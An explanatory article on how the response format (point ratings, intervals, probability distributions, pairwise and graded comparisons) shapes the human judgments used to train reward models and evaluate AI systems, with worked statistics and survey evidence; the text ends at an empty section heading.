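# How the response format affects human judgments used to oversee AI: ratings, intervals, probabilities and pairwise choices

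## What raters are asked for and how their answers are used

Developers of AI systems rely on human judgments of the systems' outputs to train models or measure how they behave. A rater reads one answer, or two answers to the same prompt, and judges what they have read. The response format is the form in which the rater must give that judgment, as distinct from the question asked and the material shown. It may be a score, a range, a set of probabilities or a choice between two answers. The same opinion is recorded differently in each format, and later calculations use only what was recorded.

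### One pair of answers in six formats

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the field's statistics, uses a pair of answers from PRISM, a public collection of people's feedback on language models. A user asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, answered "Jacob Zuma", who had left office in 2018. OpenAI's GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update and advised checking a current source because political positions change. The GPT-4 answer won. The table shows how a hypothetical rater who agrees with that verdict would give it in six formats. In the formats that take one item at a time, the rater judges the GPT-4 answer.

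| Format | Answer | What it records | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point rating, 1–7 | 6 | A position on the scale | How sure the rater is |
| Interval response | 5 to 7, with 95% probability | A position and an amount of doubt | Which values in the range are likelier |
| Distribution response | 5% on 4, 20% on 5, 50% on 6, 25% on 7 | The whole shape of the doubt | The reason for the doubt |
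| Pairwise choice | GPT-4 | The order of the two answers | The size of the gap, and whether either answer is good |
| Graded comparison | GPT-4 much better | The order and a rough size of the gap | Whether either answer is good |
| Response set | 6 or 7 | Every score the rater finds reasonable | How strongly the rater leans to each |

A point rating is a single score for one item, on labelled steps or a continuous slider. An interval response gives a lower and an upper bound, with or without a stated probability that the true value lies between them. Without that probability, the width is hard to interpret, because one rater who answers "5 to 7" may be nearly certain of the range while another thinks it only as likely as not. A distribution response spreads one rater's probabilities over several possible values. A a point rating and an interval can be computed from the distribution (here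 the mean is 5.95, and the scores from 5 to 7 hold 95 percent of the probability), but the distribution can't be recovered from a rating of 6. The distribution is still ambiguous unless the instructions say what the probabilities are about. They could reflect the rater's doubt about the facts, uncertainty about how much the advice to check a source should count, or expectation that other raters will disagree.

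An interval assumes one true value that the rater cannot pin down, whereas a response set, which looks similar, allows that several answers are right. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) contrasts response sets with forced choice, in which the rater must pick one option. Suppose the question is whether GPT-4's advice to check a source is helpful, yes or no. A rater who finds both answers defensible still has to pick one, and the recorded answer looks the same as one from a rater who found only that answer defensible. Two options allow three response sets (yes, no, or both), so a forced choice records less information. Adding a "maybe" option recovers the missing information, provided that raters always use it when both answers seem reasonable.

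In a pairwise choice, a rater picks the better of two items shown together. Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, says the chosen answer is often not correct in any absolute sense, only better than the alternative. If both models had named a former president, the choice would still have produced a winner. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, shows that raters may split because two answers are nearly equal in value or because the difference between them is hard to notice, and that collecting more choices does not generally separate these explanations.

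Designers disagree about whether raters should be able to call two items equal. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe interfaces that allow ties, which the model then treats as an even chance of either item being preferred, and others that add an "incomparable" option and drop the pairs marked that way. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, allowed no ties, to discourage raters from avoiding a choice. Their raters made a graded comparison, marking one response as slightly better, better or much better than the other, with a separate option for pairs in which neither response was valid. The same raters had already scored each response, and in 45.5 percent of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores they still showed a consistent preference.

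### Training a model and measuring one

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model on human judgments to score any output. They then train the language model to produce outputs that score highly. Here, r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x.

For ratings, the basic training loss is squared error. The developer normalises the scale, for instance by subtracting 1 from a 1–7 rating and dividing by 6, so that a 6 becomes s = 0.833, and then trains the model to minimise

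L = (r(x, y) − s)²

A prediction of 0.70 has a loss of about 0.018, and a prediction of 0.40 has a loss of about 0.188. When several raters have scored the same answer, predicting the mean of their scores gives the lowest total loss. Some developers normalise each rater's scores separately. This corrects for a harsh rater, but it also removes a real difference if that rater happened to receive worse answers. Normalising is optional. For example, Wang and colleagues trained their HelpSteer2 regression model on unnormalised helpfulness scores from 0 to 4.

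For choices, the usual starting point is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of choosing one item over another depends on the difference between their hidden scores. With y_w for the chosen answer and y_l for the rejected one,

P(y_w chosen) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

L = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

If the reward model scores the two answers equally, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. If it scores the chosen answer 2 points higher, the probability is 0.881 and the loss is 0.127; if it scores the chosen answer 2 points lower, the loss is 2.127. When 75 percent of many raters choose the GPT-4 answer, the best-fitting gap is log 3, about 1.10. When all of them do, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap is best. Only the difference between the scores enters the formula, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. A reward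 model trained this way therefore has no point at which an answer becomes acceptable, while one trained on ratings takes such a point from the rating scale.

A graded comparison adds a strength m of 1, 2 or 3. Wang and colleagues tried two ways of using it. One subtracts m from the score difference inside σ, so a "much better" pair (m = 3) needs a score lead of 3 to bring the loss down to 0.693. The other multiplies the whole loss by m, so the same pair counts as three ordinary pairs. Lambert reports in *Lecture 8* of a 2026 course that almost everyone reduces comparisons to "chosen" and "rejected" before training and stores any ratings separately. The grades that raters spent time on then have no effect on the loss.

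Measurement uses raters' answers to describe what a model does, without changing the model. Guerdan and colleagues single out two tasks: estimating how common a property such as toxicity is among a system's outputs, and deciding which outputs to allow or suppress. Both require a cut-off, and so a judgment about how much of the property an output has. Pairwise choices instead give a win rate, the share of prompts on which raters prefer one system's answer to another's, which measures a system only relative to that other system.

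### Human labels alongside AI feedback

Much of this judging can now be done by an LLM judge, a language model used in place of a human rater. In *Lecture 7* of the same course, Lambert says a preference label costs less than one cent from an LLM judge and $1 to $10 or more from a person. He says model-written data has largely replaced human-written data for teaching models to follow instructions. The picture is mixed for preference data, and leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Evaluation still needs human judgments as its reference.

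Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or competitive programming, developers can often do without either kind of rater. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, contrast such tasks with writing an engaging story, whose pace and plot no program can check. They used more than 6,400 annotators for about 40,000 graded comparisons, and required a relevant degree for science questions and work experience for code. The market has also moved toward expert raters. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes recruiters advertising that rate for attorneys who teach and grade models.

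Human raters spend a growing part of their work checking LLM judges. For *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data-analysis tasks, three annotators blindly reviewed 450 of the judge's verdicts, half of them passes and half fails. They agreed with 419, or 93 percent. The judge had wrongly passed 22 answers and wrongly failed 9. How much such errors change a reported result depends on the system under test. If those error rates carry over to other systems, a reported pass rate of 80 percent corresponds to a true pass rate of about 73 percent, and a reported 20 percent to about 21 percent.

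In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), an author checked LLM judges by rating 65 transcripts from 1 to 10 for signs that a model had voiced suspicion of being tested. Single judges' scores differed from some of these ratings by several points. The author read the judges' verdicts and justifications while rating, so an independent check might well have found larger gaps.

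*The RAT* (2026), which studies systems that look up documents before answering, added up to 5,000 labels from an automated judge to 200 human-labelled samples. It found that the added labels could not replace even a modest amount of further human annotation, because the judge passed too many bad answers. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes having the LLM score every item and people rate a subsample, with more human ratings where the LLM predicts those ratings badly.

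### Errors that average out and errors that stay

Reliability is the degree to which repeated judgments of the same item agree, whether they come from one rater on two days or from several raters. Raw agreement overstates reliability because raters sometimes agree by chance, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. If two raters agree on 80 of 100 items and would agree on 50 by chance, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

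A reported kappa also depends on which judgments the researchers kept. In the HelpSteer2 comparisons, a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily was 0.489 for the raw answers. Wang and colleagues then kept the three most similar answers per pair and dropped pairs that still showed wide disagreement, which raised it to 0.843. Dropping pairs whose average was zero raised it further to 0.878. The final figure measures agreement in the cleaned dataset, so it is weak evidence of how well raters agree when they use the format.

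Low agreement between raters can also come from the question they are asked. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), two experts classified how models respond when users contradict them. On one label, the experts' kappa with each other was 0.54, and the LLM judge's kappa with the first expert was 0.52. Because these values are close, much of the difficulty probably lay in the categories.

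Validity is the degree to which a judgment measures what it is meant to measure. Suppose raters mark 100 factual answers as right or wrong and agree with each other on 95, but their shared verdict is correct on only 70. Their judgments are reliable but not very valid, perhaps because the raters tend to mark confident-sounding answers as right.

Random label noise is error with no consistent direction, and averaging more judgments reduces it. If single ratings scatter around an answer's true score with a standard deviation of 1.2, the mean of nine independent ratings has a standard error of 1.2 / √9 = 0.4, and the mean of 36 has a standard error of 0.2. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), an LLM judge agreed better with the average of three annotators than the annotators agreed with one another. This is probably because averaging reduced the noise in the human ratings, so the result does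 not show that the judge is better than a person.

Format bias is a consistent shift in judgments caused by the response format, and averaging does not remove it. If the layout of a scale leads raters to score half a point too high, collecting more ratings does not reduce that half-point error.

Forced choice can produce such a shift. Suppose 40 percent of raters find only "toxic" reasonable for some output, 20 percent only "not toxic", and 40 percent both. If three quarters of those who find both reasonable pick "not toxic" when forced, 50 percent of the recorded answers are "toxic", although 80 percent of raters find that label reasonable. An LLM judge could accept the same labels in the same proportions but pick "toxic" whenever it accepts both, giving 80 percent. Guerdan and colleagues model this step separately from careless rating, because the gap comes from how raters and judges choose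 when both labels are reasonable.

Lambert repeats a rule of thumb that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while AI feedback has little noise but more bias. This is a reason to pay people for ratings, since buying more of them reduces the noise. The rule holds only to the extent that the response format has not itself biased the human answers.

### Scoring probabilities

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. A rater who gives 80 percent to each of fifty factual claims is calibrated if forty prove true and overconfident if only thirty do. The corresponding fault with intervals and distributions is overprecision, which means making them narrower than one's knowledge justifies.

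Calibration alone is a weak test. If half of a set of claims are true, a rater who says 50 percent every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help identify which claims are true. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950, also measures how well a rater tells true claims from false ones. It is the average of (p − o)² over all claims, where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower is better. The rater who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. One who says 90 percent for half the claims and 10 percent for the rest, and is right nine times in ten, is also perfectly calibrated but scores 0.09.

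The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that raters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. If a rater believes that a claim has probability q of being true and reports p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on the report, and the first is zero only when p equals q. A rater who believes 70 percent has an expected penalty of 0.21 for reporting it and 0.30 for claiming certainty. Scoring by the plain distance between p and o would reverse the incentive, because the expected penalty would be 0.42 for the honest report and 0.30 for false certainty.

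Scoring a rater's probabilities requires a known outcome to compare them with. Records show who held the presidency on a given day, but no event reveals whether an answer deserved a 6 for helpfulness. A developer can score probabilities about helpfulness against the average of other raters, although this rewards raters for guessing what the others will say.

### Tests for a better format

The easiest way to test a format is to repeat the judgments and see whether they agree, since this doesn't require knowing the truth. But this test favours formats that record less detail. Two raters who score an answer 5 and 6 on a seven-point scale disagree, yet both would press the same thumbs-up button. Checking judgments against the truth is a stricter test, but it only works for items where the truth is known, and those are the items for which developers least need human taste.

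Response formats can be compared by how much information they yield per minute of rater time. A choice between two answers can carry at most one bit and a seven-point rating at most 2.8 bits, and noise removes much of either. Studies disagree about which format is easier for raters. Kaufmann and colleagues describe comparisons as generally easier to give than ratings, though each conveys little. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) treats ratings as cheaper and easier. Its ratings are only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which helps explain the difference, and length probably matters too, because comparing two long answers requires reading both. Choices are better than scores only under certain conditions, which statistical theory can specify.

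The quality of the reward model or estimate built from raters' answers is the measure closest to what developers want, but it is also the most expensive to test. It depends on every step between the rater's answer and the result. For example, if training keeps only which response won, a graded comparison cannot outperform a plain choice.

A format can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. Suppose that raters using a seven-point scale all score half a point too high but repeat their scores almost exactly, and that the same raters show no bias in pairwise choices but are inconsistent on close pairs. The scale does better on agreement. It may also do better at ranking answers to one prompt, since a shift common to every answer doesn't change their order. But it overestimates how many answers deserve at least a 5, and adding raters doesn't fix this. Pairwise choices can't provide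 that estimate, because they don't show where a 5 would be.

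## Statistical theory of scores and choices

Choices between two answers can be better data than separate scores if people make fewer errors when comparing items directly, as Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) showed in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* A pair of scores gives the size of the gap between two answers as well as their order, so a developer who collects only choices loses some information. But the argument that the developer gains nothing in return assumes that people make the same errors whether they compare two items directly or score each one separately.

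### The same scaling for both formats

Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, use one model for each format. Item j has a true quality w_j. A rating is that quality plus normally distributed noise:

rating of j = w_j + noise, with standard deviation σ_rating

For choices they use the Thurstone model, which dates from 1927. The rater perceives the gap between two items plus normal noise with standard deviation σ_choice, and picks j over k if the result is positive. This gives

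P(j chosen over k) = Φ((w_j − w_k) / σ_choice)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The Bradley-Terry model has the same form with a logistic curve in place of Φ. Choices depend only on differences, so the qualities are fixed to average zero. They must also lie within a known range, from −B to B. Without that limit the worst-case error is infinite, because once nearly everyone prefers one item, the choices look much the same whether the gap is large or enormous.

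Suppose a developer spreads n judgments evenly over d items, or over all pairs of them. For the best estimation method and the least favourable true qualities, the mean squared error per item is

ratings: σ_rating² × d/n

choices: between b_low × σ_choice² × d/n and b_high × σ_choice² × d/n

The factors b_low and b_high depend only on B and σ_choice. Doubling the judgments therefore halves the error in both formats, and doubling the items doubles it. Once n is large enough for the result to apply, neither number affects which format is better. Two inequalities decide that:

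choices are better if b_high × σ_choice² < σ_rating²

ratings are better if b_low × σ_choice² > σ_rating²

The theorem does not show which format is better between these limits, which are very far apart. With the explicit constants in the 2014 version, choices are certain to be better only if ratings are at least nine times as noisy as choices, and ratings are certain to be better only if they have less than about a seventieth of the noise of choices. Both figures assume the most favourable case, a very narrow range of quality. In *Minimax Bounds for Generalized Pairwise Comparisons*, Lee and Courtade later proved tighter lower bounds for choices. The useful part of the theorem is the shared scaling, which makes the decision depend only on the noise per judgment and the range of quality.

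The result also requires well-chosen pairs. If raters compare each item only with its neighbours in a chain, errors accumulate along the chain, and the error per item grows at least as fast as d²/n. If the items fall into groups and raters never compare items from different groups, the choices don't show how the groups rank relative to each other. Preference data for language models usually has this structure, since raters compare answers to the same prompt. A reward model can connect the prompts only by generalising from one to another.

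### Noise measured on a crowdsourcing site

In the version published in 2016, Shah et al. report seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In each experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 100 workers to either rate items or compare them. They then converted each worker's ratings into choices by comparing the answers to consecutive questions, counting a tie as half an error. Five tasks had true answers. The tagline and search tasks had none, so "error" there means the share of answers on which workers disagreed with one another.

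| Task | Error, choices | Error, ratings | Time, choices | Time, ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of a circle | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Age from a photograph | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distance between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of a piano note | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of a product tagline | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
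| Relevance of a search result | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Direct choices had fewer errors in six of the seven tasks, but the advantage was large only for circles and piano notes. Of the last two tasks, which are the closest to judging AI outputs, one favoured ratings and the other choices, both slightly. The 2014 version gave an error of 46 percent for rated distances, so readers who rely on it will overstate the case for choices.

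The times in the table are for whole tasks, and both versions of a task contained the same items. A worker who sees ten items as five pairs gives five answers instead of ten, so the table doesn't show that one choice is faster than one rating.

Subtracting one rating from another combines the noise of both, so the difference has a standard deviation of √2 × σ_rating. Since direct choices usually had fewer errors than these subtractions, Shah et al. conclude that σ_choice < √2 × σ_rating. In the 2015 version, they drew the stronger conclusion that σ_choice < σ_rating, which doesn't follow. A rough calculation, treating all pairs in a task as equally far apart, puts σ_choice at 0.87 times σ_rating for circles and 1.25 times for distances.

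The researchers also pooled the answers of five workers at a time to estimate the true values in three tasks. Choices ordered the items better than ratings in all three. For distances, Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect order and about 0 for a random one, was 0.547 with choices and 0.085 with ratings. The squared error of the estimated values was also lower with choices for distances (0.168 against 0.330) and piano notes (0.444 against 0.508), but about the same for spelling mistakes (0.358 against 0.350). Wild guesses probably explain part of the result for distances. A worker who guesses that two American cities are 10,000 miles apart shifts an average a long way but has only one vote in a comparison. The Gaussian rating model assigns almost no probability to such guesses.

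### What one choice reveals about a gap

The theorem leaves realistic noise levels undecided, but a calculation for a single pair covers them. Fisher information measures how much an observation tells about an unknown quantity. Its inverse is a variance, so it can express a choice as an equivalent numerical measurement of the quality gap. Let Δ be the gap, and let the probability of choosing the better item follow a logistic curve with scale s, where a larger s means noisier choices:

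p = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/s))

As the gap grows, p changes at the rate p(1 − p)/s. A yes-or-no outcome has variance p(1 − p). The Fisher information is the squared rate divided by the variance:

[p(1 − p)/s]² / [p(1 − p)] = p(1 − p)/s²

When the gap between two items is zero, the choice probability p is 0.5 and the information is 1/(4s²), so one choice gives as much information about the gap as a direct measurement with variance 4s². When the gap is 4s, p is 0.982 and the equivalent variance rises to about 57s². Rating each item once and taking the difference estimates the gap with variance 2σ_rating², whatever the size of the gap.

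| Gap | Choose the better item | Equivalent variance of one choice | One choice beats two ratings if σ_rating is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4s² | 1.4s |
| s | 73% | 5.1s² | 1.6s |
| 2s | 88% | 9.5s² | 2.2s |
| 4s | 98% | 57s² | 5.3s |

Suppose ratings on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.2 and choices have a scale s of 0.6 points. Rating two answers once each then estimates the gap between them with a variance of 2.88. If the answers are equally good, one choice between them is as informative as an estimate with a variance of 1.44, half that of the two ratings. If they are 2.4 points apart, the equivalent variance is about 20, and it takes about seven choices to match the two ratings.

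The result is different if the developer only needs to know which answer is better. At the same gap of 2.4 points, a single choice is correct 98 percent of the time, while two ratings put the answers in the right order 92 percent of the time. Choices can therefore be better than ratings for ranking answers, even though they are worse for measuring how far apart two answers are.

The thresholds in the table compare one choice with two ratings because both require reading the same two items. For a large set of nearly equal items, the 1.4s threshold also applies to equal numbers of judgments. Near a gap of zero, the Thurstone curve matches a logistic curve with s = 0.63 × σ_choice. With this conversion, the rough estimates above put σ_rating between 1.3 and 1.8 times s in the crowdsourced tasks. These values fall on both sides of the 1.4s threshold, so neither format was clearly better, even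 for close items.

*Reviving The Classics* (2025) uses Fisher information to select pairs for training reward models. It recommends pairs that differ in varied ways and whose outcome is not close to certain. But a pair that splits raters evenly is informative only if they notice the relevant difference. In Xing's model, attention multiplies the effect of the quality gap by a factor β, and the information in a choice scales with β². If raters register only a tenth of the difference between two close answers, learning which is better takes about a hundred times as many choices.

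Attention that varies between pairs can produce a wrong ranking. In an example from Xing, A is better than B and B is better than C, but the difference between B and C is much easier to see. Suppose 60 percent of raters choose A over B, 60 percent choose A over C, and 88 percent choose B over C. Every majority is correct, but if each pair is compared equally often, B wins more comparisons in total than A, so a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the results ranks B first.

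Xing also tested whether a single hidden score per model can explain votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two language models. In 15,001 votes on 32 models, 4.2 percent of the variation was cyclic, meaning no set of scores could reproduce it. Sampling noise alone would give about 2.5 percent. A single score per model therefore doesn't fully explain these votes, but the error is small. Pooling different users and prompts could also produce cycles, so the result doesn't show that attention caused them.

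### Leniency and distorted scales

Some raters give higher scores than others to the same work. If one person rates two items, subtracting the scores removes that person's leniency, and leniency doesn't affect a choice between the items. If a different person rates each item, the difference in their leniency is added to the estimated gap between the items. When leniency varies between raters with standard deviation τ, the variance of that estimate rises from 2σ_rating² to 2σ_rating² + 2τ². With σ_rating = 1.2 and τ = 1, it rises from 2.88 to 4.88.

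This advantage comes from having one person judge both items, so a developer can get it with ratings too. Adding raters also helps if the developer assigns items to them at random, so that lenient raters don't receive mostly one system's answers.

Raters' scales can differ in more complicated ways, but their scores can still contain useful information beyond the order in which each person ranks items. Wang and Shah (2018) prove this in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, contrary to many researchers' conclusion that only the order is trustworthy. They consider two reviewers who score one item each, with the items assigned at random. A single score gives no ranking, so a method that uses only rankings has to guess which item is better. Wang and Shah's method picks the higher-scored item with a probability that rises with the difference between the scores, and it always beats guessing as long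 as each reviewer gives better items higher scores.

For example, suppose a lenient reviewer would give a good item 0.9 and a poor one 0.7, while a strict reviewer would give them 0.3 and 0.1. Each reviewer scores one item, assigned at random. If the lenient reviewer gets the good item, the scores are 0.9 and 0.1, and the higher score is right. If the lenient reviewer gets the poor item, the scores are 0.7 and 0.3, and the higher score is wrong. Always trusting the higher score therefore succeeds half the time. Trusting it more when the difference is large does better, because the difference is 0.8 when the higher score is right and 0.4 when it is wrong. One of the rules that Wang and Shah suggest succeeds 54 percent of the time. They exclude quick crowdsourced tasks, where people's scores may not even match their own rankings.

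Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, study how distorted rating scales affect an algorithm that learns the best action in each situation from a fixed set of human judgments. In one example, raters report on average the square of the true quality on a scale from 0 to 1. Items with true quality 0.1 and 0.2 then receive average ratings of 0.01 and 0.04, so their order stays the same but the gap shrinks by more than two thirds. Under such extreme distortion, they prove a better guarantee for learning from pairwise choices than from ratings. When they assumed equally strong bias and noise in the choices, the provable advantage disappeared. They infer that choices succeed in practice because people's choices are less biased and less noisy, but they assume this about people and do not prove it.

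### What choices between answers cannot reveal

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that learning from comparisons favours a high median over a high average. Suppose one system's answers are always worth 5, while another's are worth 4 on 60 percent of prompts and 10 on the rest. The first system wins 60 percent of comparisons, although the second system's answers are worth 6.4 on average.

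In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove that no training method can reliably solve this problem using only choices between answers to the same prompt. In their example, model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100. Model B gives slightly better answers on two other prompts, and each improvement is worth 0.2. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, but its improvements total 0.4, compared with 100 for model A.

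The proof needs only two prompts. Model 1 answers the first one better, and model 2 answers the second one better. Two developers agree on both judgments, but one prefers model 1 because they care more about the first prompt, and the other prefers model 2 because they care more about the second. Both developers would produce the same dataset of choices. A training method has only the dataset to work from, so it must select the same model for both developers, and that model is wrong for one of them. Collecting more choices of the same kind doesn't help, because the developers would agree on those too.

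The theorem doesn't cover every kind of choice. A developer could ask a rater to choose between the medical correction and both of the small improvements, and the answer would settle the example. Choices between gambles can also measure the sizes of the improvements. A rater who is indifferent between one small improvement for certain and a 1-in-500 chance of the medical correction values the correction 500 times as much. Whitfill and Slocum mention such lottery choices as future work.

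Their second theorem shows that numerical data are sufficient. For each pair of answers y and y′ to prompt x, the rater states w, the most they would pay to get y′ instead of y. The developer fits a reward r by minimising the sum of

(r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − w)²

and selects the model with the highest average reward. If the data cover every prompt and every pair of answers, this is always the model that the developer prefers. They also collected more than 25,000 such judgments and used them in training.

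Adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change which model is best, even if the constant differs between prompts. The method therefore needs only the differences in reward between answers to the same prompt, measured in a unit that is consistent across prompts. Ordinary rating scales don't provide such a unit, since a rise from 2 to 3 may represent a much larger improvement on one prompt than on another. Graded comparisons have the same weakness, because "much better" can describe the correction of a medical error on one prompt and a clearer layout on another.

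### The assumptions behind the two theorems

Whitfill and Slocum assume that the value of a model is a sum over prompts. This assumption fails for a developer who thinks a second dangerous answer does more damage than the first, because users then lose trust in the whole system. They also assume that value is proportional to money, so one $5 improvement is worth exactly as much as five $1 improvements.

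Comparing amounts between raters is the harder problem. The theorems concern the preferences of one developer, but several people supply the data, and a dollar may mean more to one than to another. Whitfill and Slocum propose dividing each rater's amounts by their standard deviation. As with normalised ratings, this works only if the raters see similar prompts. For example, one rater might see medical prompts, with amounts that vary by about $50, while another sees questions of style, with amounts that vary by about 10 cents. After the division, a $50 correction and a 10-cent improvement both count as 1, so the difference in their importance is lost.

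In the impossibility theorem, each preference is also a fixed yes or no, with no information about how often people choose each answer. Real choices are noisy. If the noise were the same on every prompt, the Bradley-Terry model could recover the size of each preference from these frequencies, at least for moderate gaps. Whitfill and Slocum object that nearly everyone will prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to one with it, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice. The frequencies are about the same in both cases, although the stakes are very different. They add that most datasets contain only one choice per pair, which is too few to estimate a frequency.

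The second objection is weaker, because a reward model can pool similar pairs. The first is strong, and the Fisher calculation supports it. At a gap of 10s, only about one choice in 22,000 goes to the worse answer, so no realistic dataset could distinguish that gap from one of 100s. A large gap can also be entirely absent from the choice frequencies if most raters overlook the medical error, as in Xing's model.

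### Measuring the noise

These results cannot show how noisy real people's judgments are in each format. Shah and colleagues therefore advise developers to collect a few judgments in both formats on items with known answers and estimate the noise before choosing. For AI outputs, estimating the noise requires experiments in which people judge the same outputs in different formats.

Such a pilot needs more judgments when the difference between the formats is smaller. For circles, the error rates were 6 percent in one format and 17 percent in the other. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that large at the usual 5 percent significance level, a developer needs about 130 independent judgments in each format. For a difference like the one for search results, 31 percent against 35 percent, the developer needs about 2,200 in each format.

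## Survey and psychometric experiments on scales, comparisons and interval answers

Psychologists have compared response formats for about a century, mostly by asking people about attitudes, purchases, moods or schoolwork. Few of their experiments involved AI outputs, but many gave people the same questions and varied the form of the answer, so they can be used to estimate how much the format affects people's judgments.

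### How many points a scale needs

Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, asked 149 people, most of them students, to rate a shop or restaurant they had visited. Everyone rated the same five features, such as promptness of service, on scales with 2 to 11 points and on a scale from 0 to 100. One to three weeks later, 129 of them repeated the ratings. The last two columns of the table give the respondents' average opinions of each scale, out of 100.

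| Points | Retest reliability | Correlation with overall score | Quick to use | Lets people express their feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 87 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 87 | 40 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 85 | 64 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 84 | 69 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 83 | 76 |
| 101 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 71 | 79 |

Reliability peaked at 0.94 for the eight- and nine-point scales. Among scales with at least five points, the only significant differences in reliability were between these two and the 101-point scale. The correlations with the overall score, a rough test of validity, did not differ significantly. The overall score was a number from 0 to 100, which may have favoured the 101-point scale.

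Rounding explains why extra points soon stop helping. Suppose a rater's impressions of an answer scatter with a standard deviation of 1.2 on a range from 1 to 7. Rounding them to steps of width h adds a variance of about h²/12, so the total error is

√(1.2² + h²/12)

With three points (1, 4 and 7), h is 3 and the error is 1.48. With seven points the error is 1.23, and with 101 points it is 1.20. Going from three points to seven therefore removes most of the rounding error, and going from seven to 101 removes little more. A more consistent rater, whose impressions scatter by only 0.3, has an error of 0.42 on seven points and 0.30 on 101, and so gains more from the finer scale. *Searching for the optimal number of response alternatives for the distress scale* (2019) describes a 1980 review in which Cox made the same argument in terms of signal and noise. Cox advised against scales with two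 or three points and saw no benefit beyond nine.

Yang, Sung and Chou (2026), in *How continuous is continuous enough?*, report partly conflicting results from a larger experiment. They gave 3,434 Taiwanese pupils a test of career interests in ten formats, from a five-point scale to a continuous line. The gains from adding points slowed between seven and eight points, but the 101-point scale and the continuous line were the most reliable. For interest in practical work, reliability was 0.63 with five points, 0.73 with seven and 0.84 with the line.

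The comparison between the five-point and seven-point scales is stronger evidence than the comparison with the line, because the same 371 pupils used both scales. Other classes used the line, and reliability is higher in groups whose interests vary more, so the difference may partly reflect the pupils. Preston and Colman also measured reliability differently, by comparing answers given on two dates, while Yang and colleagues estimated it from a statistical model of answers given in one session. With the second method, a pupil who favoured the high end of the line that day would appear reliable even if the habit had gone a week later.

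Yang and colleagues also simulated tests of different lengths. Replacing a three-point scale with a continuous line raised reliability from 0.810 to 0.856 on an 11-question test, but only from 0.967 to 0.977 on a 61-question test. Raters of AI outputs often give one score per answer, so rounding errors have little chance to average out. This is a reason to avoid thumbs-up buttons and three-point scales when the size of a difference matters.

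### Raters who use the ends and raters who use the middle

Some people habitually choose the ends of a scale and others stay near the middle. *Using a Mixed IRT Model to Assess the Scale Usage* (2017) cites an estimate that such habits cause up to 25 percent of the variation in questionnaire scores. It also cites an experiment by Chang in which these habits accounted for more of the variation on a six-point scale than on a four-point one. Because the habits are stable, they can raise retest reliability. If habit accounts for 25 percent of the variance and reliability is 0.90, only 65 percent of the variance is left for real differences between the things rated.

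Longer scales can still be more reliable after correction. *Psychometric benefits of self-chosen rating scales over given rating scales* (2024) reports corrected reliability of 0.64 to 0.67 for four-point scales and 0.72 to 0.82 for eleven-point scales. The six-point and eleven-point scales were more reliable when respondents chose them. A developer could hardly let people rating AI outputs choose their own scales, because their scores would no longer share a scale.

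In most of these questionnaires, each person rates something different, such as their own mood or a restaurant they chose, and the researchers want to know how people differ. AI developers want to compare outputs, so raters' scoring habits are a source of error for them. Suppose one rater scores two answers 7 and 1, while two others score them 3 and 4. The first answer has the higher average, 4.3 against 3.0, although two of the three raters prefer the second. The average is right if the first rater's preference really is much stronger, and wrong if that rater always uses the ends of the scale. A pairwise choice avoids this problem by giving each rater one vote.

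### Sliders and labelled steps

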